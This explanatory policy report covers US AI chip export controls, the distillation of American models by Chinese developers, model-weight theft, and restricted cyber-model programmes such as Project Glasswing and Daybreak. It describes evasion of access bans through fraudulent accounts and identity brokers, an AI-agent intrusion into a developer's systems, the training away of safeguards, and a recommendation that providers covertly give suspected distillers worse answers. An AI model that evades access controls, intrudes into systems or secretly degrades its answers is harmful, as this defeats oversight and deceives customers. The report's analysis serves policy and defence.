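American and allied companies could store weights in middle-group countries if they protected them well enough. The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and the server rooms could not have windows. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes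 a second, which is slower than most home internet connections, would have needed such an interface. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

The control did not apply to open-weight models. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also have invited a free-speech challenge like the one the encryption rules faced in the 1990s. BIS exempted closed models too if they were less capable than the best open-weight model, since an adversary could download the better one. This was sensible, but it gave foreign developers some influence over American controls. If a Chinese company published a strong enough model, weaker American closed models would automatically become exempt.

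Training compute was also an imperfect measure of capability. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then eight months after a model was trained at the threshold, a developer could match it with 5 × 10^25 operations and need no licence. BIS could have lowered the threshold to account for this, but Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it to keep pace with frontier models.

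### Objections and replies

On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said it was concerned about the limits on some EU member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would have divided the EU's single market, in which goods otherwise move freely. The Diplomat (2025) described the rule as an attempt to create a two-tiered world order in which a few countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that it would probably backfire.

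Brookings objected that the government would create an artificial shortage of chips in the middle group of countries and then choose a few American companies to distribute them. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia, which would have lost sales, opposed the rule from the start. Microsoft also asked the new administration to remove the caps, even though it could have expected to be one of the favoured cloud companies. This is some evidence that the opposition was about more than Nvidia's revenue.

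Chip designers and cloud companies warned that the limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*. This was unlikely in the short run. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Even if China had exported all of them to the middle-group countries, each would have received about 1,300 on average. A single buyer could have imported more than that from the United States under the small-order exception. The warning is more convincing over a decade, because a government that expects rationing has a reason to support another supplier early.

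Supporters thought the caps would make smuggling harder. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (RIN 0694-AJ90)* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and asked the administration to strengthen it. The company wanted a lower limit on small orders, because smugglers could stay just under the existing one, but also more chips for middle-group countries with secure data centres. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so its interests were roughly the opposite of Nvidia's. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) article, written while the new administration was reconsidering the rule, favoured keeping some form of country tiers but making a series of changes.

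### Rescission without repeal

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Exporters would have had to comply two days later, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The caps were therefore never tested, and nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or sent customers to Huawei.

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS did not specifically say what would happen to the control on model weights.

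The rule remained legally in place. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that the announcement had only started the repeal process and that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO nevertheless treated the instruction not to enforce the original rule as a separate rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

This limbo may have opened a loophole for the Chinese companies the controls targeted. The Diffusion Rule had narrowed an older clause on those companies' foreign subsidiaries to weaker chips, because its new worldwide licence requirement covered the stronger ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether any rule still covered sales of the stronger chips to the subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disagreed about whether the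 loophole had ever existed. BIS settled the question for future sales with its May 2026 guidance, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule.

The simpler replacement proved hard to write. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Tom's Hardware described draft rules circulating at the time as more restrictive and more complex than Biden's, with an easy process only for shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. The formal repeal took 18 months and came in the November 2026 rule on remote access (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

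### Deals, export packages and Pax Silica

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of publishing caps. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the press reported a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The approvals that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Even at the B200's lower TPP, that is about 1.26 billion TPP for each company, well above the old national cap but in the same range as the 1.58 billion that an approved company could have held at the time. The Diffusion Rule may therefore have allowed G42 a similar amount.

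A government could read the Diffusion Rule, though, and see what it had to do to get more chips. In a bilateral deal, chips are one item in a wider negotiation, so a country may get them for investing in America or making some other concession unrelated to how well it guards them.

The administration also began promoting AI exports. A July 2025 executive order in the Federal Register made it American policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by adversaries, and created the American AI Exports Program. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which the law firm Baker Botts says combine hardware, data, models, security and applications. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reports that the Commerce Department wanted to offer allies and partners a "menu" of these packages. The October 2025 launch disappointed some of the companies it was meant to help,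 and one industry source quoted by PYMNTS called it "extremely underwhelming". The programme treats foreign demand for chips as a market that China might otherwise win, a change from the Diffusion Rule, which treated it mainly as a risk to manage.

The third replacement is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom founded it in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Ten more countries, including Italy, signed in one week in June 2026. *The Chip Enclosure* (Vargas, 2026) presents Italy's accession as part of a slow walling-off of China. The European Commission signed for the EU that same week (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).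 By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

Signatories promise to cooperate on supply chains and investment, but the declaration gives them no quota of chips. The AI Opportunity Statement, also from 2026, has 35 signatories and concerns AI access and adoption. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the statement commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Those policies have little to do with whether a country can keep chips from smugglers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* raises the concern that Europe bargains from weakness because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy, even though it controls the supply of lithography machines through ASML.

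### Who counts as trusted

Singapore's position changed with each policy. The Diffusion Rule capped its chip imports in January 2025. Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica that December, and in November 2026 BIS listed it among five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. A government can be a reliable partner while companies on its territory resell chips to China, so political alignment is a poor guide to where chips will end up. A single ranking of countries has to combine alignment with diversion risk.

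The November rule is narrower because it names countries with a specific problem and takes into account who uses a data centre. It still relies on nationality by exempting buyers with American headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explain. Washington can punish an American company more easily, but may find its customers no easier to check. The Diffusion Rule dealt with this more directly by basing company approvals on who owned the chips, who used them and how well the owner protected them. But those approvals would have required far more inspectors and paperwork than a list of countries.

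Countries outside the top group also have to be able to trust the United States. Between January 2025 and November 2026, middle-group countries faced a published cap, a promise of simpler rules, private negotiations and, in some cases, a new licence requirement. A government planning a data centre that will take years to build can't rely on any of these lasting. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the United States can withdraw an ally's access to frontier models within days, whatever the state of the alliance. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and pool computing capacity with their neighbours. A US-led AI partnership built on such guarantees would give allies more than Pax Silica does, but the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to change policy.

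## Distillation and theft: how a restricted model can be copied

The Diffusion Rule would have kept the weights of the strongest closed models in the United States and allied countries, but let companies elsewhere use those models over a network. That left room for distillation, which requires only a model's answers to cross a border, not chips or weights. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

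### What a student model learns from its teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a weaker "student" model learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training makes this sum as small as possible:

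−Σ p(w) log q(w).

Customers of a closed model normally see only the token the teacher chose, w*. A student that learns from their saved answers can therefore only reduce

−log q(w*).

Suppose the teacher gives one way of continuing a proof 60% and another 40%. The first method shows the student both options at once. The second shows it one of them, and the student needs many examples to learn the proportions. For this reason Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

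A model can still learn a lot from another model's text alone, especially if the text includes reasoning steps. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

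A provider can hide the weights, the probabilities and most of the model's reasoning, but it can't hide the answers, because customers pay for them. A clear, correct solution helps a student model for much the same reason it helps a person. Some providers show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, but this gives only limited protection against copying. In experiments with GPT, Claude and Gemini, *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that such summaries improved a small student's performance a lot on easy maths problems, but only a little on harder ones.

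Distillation doesn't give the student all of the teacher's abilities. The student learns little about skills that nobody asked the teacher to show, and it can copy the teacher's habits without learning when they are useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that students of reasoning models made their answers about 2.44 times as long as before, whether the problem was easy or hard. Much of the progress in recent models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The student has to make those attempts itself, using its developer's compute.

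Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as refusing to help with bioweapons, but research suggests that some caution can carry over. *Imprinting* (2026) tested teachers that differed in how much they prioritised safety over completing the task, and found that students could take on their teacher's disposition from correct answers to ordinary tasks. However, general caution is much weaker protection than training a model to refuse specific requests, and a developer can train the caution away.

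### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it told US senators and White House officials about a bigger campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. That campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

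The last column of the table uses Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer vision | 34–85 billion |
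| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude's capabilities generally | 290–720 billion |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four, but its total was so small that Interconnects judges it would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The MiniMax and Moonshot totals were large enough to matter. For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its own model, Olmo 3.

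Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases evidence from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Most of this evidence is in Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale in a White House memo. By July he was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, while praising ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, announced in NSA (2026), that named DeepSeek,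 Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies listed the models that each company had allegedly distilled. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through malicious distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

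### China's reply

China's government has denied the accusation and defended the practice. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published in July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked any actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

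Anthropic objects to people opening thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban, and a general defence of distillation does not address that complaint. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and frontier developers distil their own models to make smaller ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models, but those developers are downloading models that have been published.

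The ministry has a stronger case about the double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that the American companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. The contract terms also aren't aimed only at China. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, and Lambert recalls that American academics used to worry about breaking those rules too.

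### How much of China's progress it explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the Chinese companies develop AI. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

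In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) expects Chinese developers to manage well without access to American models. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' answers. He argues that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write worked solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese companies use American models because they are cheaper and less trouble than people. The answers they collect mostly get a model started on a type of problem, and reinforcement learning then produces most of the improvement. DeepSeek has shown that this first step is optional by successfully training a version of its R1 model to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd.

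That experiment is good evidence for maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer and reward a lucky success. It is weaker evidence for long tasks that use many tools, which Moonshot and MiniMax were after, because a model that almost never completes such a task has few successes to learn from. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time, since reinforcement learning is a growing part of training and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks a stronger teacher helps most when a developer moves into a new area.

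According to CyberScoop, the government agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that they say Moonshot distilled for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any real effect on K3. Both could be right, since Moonshot might have collected answers that it had little time to use. China's commerce ministry argues more broadly that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. This is less convincing for developers that collect answers continuously. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

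Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in finished models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the company whose AI had written a given text. The best were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues say distillation is one possible reason. But these models may have picked up the style from AI-written text on the public internet, and a model can copy another's style without gaining much of its skill.

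A more direct test compares a suspected student with several possible teachers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) correctly identified six of seven models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, with no false alarms when R1 was left off the list of candidates. It also found a possible trace of OpenAI's o1 in R1. In separate controlled tests, accuracy fell from 83% to 61% when the teacher had not been used to calibrate the method. Even a reliable test would show only that distillation had happened, not how much the student had gained, which Just Security notes is hard to measure from outside.

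The best evidence that access matters is the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Better defences against distillation helped cause the delay, although American chip rules were tightening at about the same time. The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and compute, but does not show that it is central to their work. It could still matter a great deal to a policy of keeping a lead. If the lead is six months and distillation saves the follower two, stopping it would extend the lead by a third.

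### Bans, identity checks and detection

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, so that a developer could no longer sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Amodei has said that cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. But the ban also keeps a competitor's engineers from using or studying the product, and it excludes employees of Chinese-owned companies who have nothing to do with training AI.

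A rule about ownership only stops customers who disclose their owners. Lawfare describes a grey market in which middlemen resell access and supply false identities, or recruit real people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. The buyers include students, professors and software developers as well as AI companies. Most want to use a model they can't legally buy, and their requests help hide the distillers' requests. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, a House committee report found that Chinese users kept their access even as companies tightened their controls.

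Stricter checks also burden honest customers. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often used those routes. Quick, cheap access also matters most to these groups. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said that the companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success, and that they must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

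Distillers are hard to detect by their behaviour because each account can look normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the number of accounts in the Alibaba campaign at nearly 25,000. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days come to about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. An AI company therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests about one narrow skill.

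Even a good detector will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99% of the distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 24,750 distillers and 99,750 ordinary customers, so four out of five flagged accounts will be innocent. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary customers, that share falls to 29%. This is why the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate.

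The problem becomes more serious if customers don't know that the company suspects them. The three agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every ordinary customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way to find out. These customers wouldn't know to appeal, as they could if their accounts were closed, and they might install code that is subtly wrong.

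Some providers hide their models' reasoning from everyone. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Hiding it takes away one way for honest users to check how the model reached its answer, and distillers can still learn from the output that is shown. Meanwhile, the Jamestown Foundation found published Chinese research on distilling models without being detected, much of it by people with links to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

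A company could stop most distillation by offering its best models only inside its own products, where it controls what people can do with them. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access to its models, because too many customers depend on that access.

### Stealing the weights

Distillation can copy only what is in the outputs that users can see. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, even if the developer has never released it. Safeguards that depend on monitoring accounts no longer apply, and the thief can train away those built into the model.

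In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could usually stop.

| RAND level | Strongest attacker the developer can usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
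| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND described level 5 attackers as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It judged that no company could yet stop them, and that stopping them would probably require help from national security agencies. The scale is useful, but it dates from a time when a large attack needed many skilled people. AI agents can now do part of that work, so a small group may be able to mount an attack that RAND would have expected only from a much larger group.

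Developers have mostly aimed for the middle of this scale. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends about level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and levels 3 or 4 for those that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These are the companies' own targets, so they don't show how well the protection works. They are consistent with IAPS's judgement that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states.

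The companies are therefore least prepared to stop attacks by states that want an American model for strategic reasons. Serving a popular model makes theft harder to prevent, because every data centre that runs it needs a copy of the weights.

### What intruders and insiders have taken

The publicly known cases so far involve business information and trade secrets, with no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations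 with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for security testing, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Both companies had a reason to present the incident in their own way, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic's business depends on trust. Still, the incident shows that AI agents can get into a leading developer's office systems quickly, though not that they could have reached the weights, which companies normally keep on separate, better-protected systems.

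Insiders already have access that an outside attacker has to gain. On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recording of executives might reveal research plans or security arrangements, but nobody could use it to reproduce a model.

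An earlier case at Google involved more valuable material. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026.

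There have also been reports of Chinese access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model. Access to a hosted model is serious because an intruder can use it to look for software flaws and save its answers. But the weights stay on the company's computers, and the company can cut off the intruder once it discovers the access.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it quietly.

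A stolen model also loses value as the leader's models improve. At the pace METR measured, after a year its time horizon would be about a tenth of the leading model's. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to build the next model. Secrets about chips and training methods may be more useful for building that model than the stolen weights.

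## Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber: giving defenders a head start

A developer can decide who uses its model first, even if attackers will eventually steal, copy or build an equally strong one. The order matters in cybersecurity because attackers who catch up later can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders this head start.

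### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, the May 2025 paper that proposed favouring defenders through differential access, assumes that attackers will catch up. They can use open-weight models just behind the frontier or steal a better model, and a strong intelligence service can build its own. If a developer refuses dangerous requests from everyone, defenders will therefore face attackers using tools that defenders have never been allowed to use.

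To choose an approach, the developer first tests what the model can do and estimates what others could build with it. It then picks a specific goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and rates possible defenders by how securely they could handle the model and how much of society depends on them. Defenders usually have to be more competent to get a stronger model.

The paper's options are to promote access, manage it or deny it by default. Promotion can include subsidies, and makes most sense if open-weight models already have the same capabilities. Managed access can give different users different functions. The paper reserves denial by default for capabilities that would give users power close to that of a hostile state.

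The competence requirement is a problem because the organisations that can use a powerful model most safely usually need the least help. Patients depend on a small hospital, but it may have nobody who can run such a model. One solution in the paper is testing as a service, where a government or developer keeps the model, uses it to attack the hospital's network with permission, and gives the hospital a list of weaknesses.

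### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put something close to denial by default into practice on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

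Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own and open-source code, and to test whether they could break into their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published the same day by Willison, an independent programmer, supported the restriction.

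In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as the programme then had.

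Anthropic has since widened access. It publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its next model that blocks cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. In August it began running Mythos 5, the less restricted version, inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of such a product might receive a suggested patch but could not ask the model to write an attack. On October 6 it opened three tiers of direct access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

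| Anthropic tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

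All three tiers include recent Mythos models. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the top tier, for which it reviews applications with the US government. The bottom tier is open to individual researchers who pay for a Claude plan, prove their identity and describe their security work. In six months, access to Mythos-class models had widened from about 50 hand-picked organisations to any individual researcher who could pass the bottom tier's review.

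This makes it harder to tell defenders from criminals. The grey-market sellers who recruit real people to pass identity checks for distillers could do the same for criminals. Anthropic guards against this mainly by still blocking offensive work in the bottom tier and by normally keeping records of what approved users do. Criminals would gain more from Red Team Access, but to get it an organisation needs background checks on its staff, devices it controls and evidence of earlier security work.

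### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began by verifying users in larger numbers instead of picking a small group. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, already covered the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber and offered three levels of access once GPT-5.5 came out. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Users with specialised, authorised tasks got a preview of a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger verification and tighter account controls.

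OpenAI expanded the programme under the name Daybreak. In June it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). By August Daybreak had two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced research into flaws, along with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen security for others.

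OpenAI has also moved further towards promoting defenders' access. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services. A week later, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price.

By autumn Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes looked much alike, with a defensive tier that was fairly easy to enter and stricter checks for offensive work, although the companies had started from different judgements about risk. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's small initial group with OpenAI's "controlled acceleration", which favours wider distribution with graduated safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon, who both helped develop the idea of differential access, point out that their 2025 paper had named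 Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as suitable members of a small defensive coalition. All three became Glasswing partners.

### The pause on general release

Anthropic moved back towards restriction on November 30, 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In May the company had said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of Mythos-class models. Fable 5 was its attempt to build such safeguards. The pause suggests that Anthropic does not expect its current safeguards to be enough for its next models.

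Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted defenders, as it did with Mythos Preview, while pausing its general release. The pause would then lengthen defenders' head start over attackers who would otherwise have used the public version. But it would bind only Anthropic, and attackers could still find a substitute elsewhere, which is why even an indefinite delay helped defenders only modestly in Commey's model.

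### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic reported on May 22 that in roughly the first month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The figures it gave in May for serious flaws show where the work slowed down.

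| Flaws in open-source projects rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(Some of the 530 reports had skipped the human check because the maintainers wanted them immediately.)

Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw, and some maintainers patch without announcing it. The company also admitted that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

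Seven months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reported that by November 2 Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) summed up the criticism in the title *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

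The figure of 217 is too low for the whole programme. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed it, and the ledger does not cover what partners find in their own code. The ledger may also be incomplete for open source. In September, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202.

But the higher number is also disappointing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic as having reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by May 22. Even if all 421 patches were for those flaws, about three-quarters of the reports had not led to a known patch. The 90-day deadline for those reports had passed by the end of August, so waiting for the deadline can't explain all of the missing patches. The true share of neglected flaws is smaller, since some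 reports were probably mistaken or duplicates and some maintainers will have fixed flaws quietly.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had repaired them in time. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in how the public rates a rival source, though its counts come mostly from public records that others can check.

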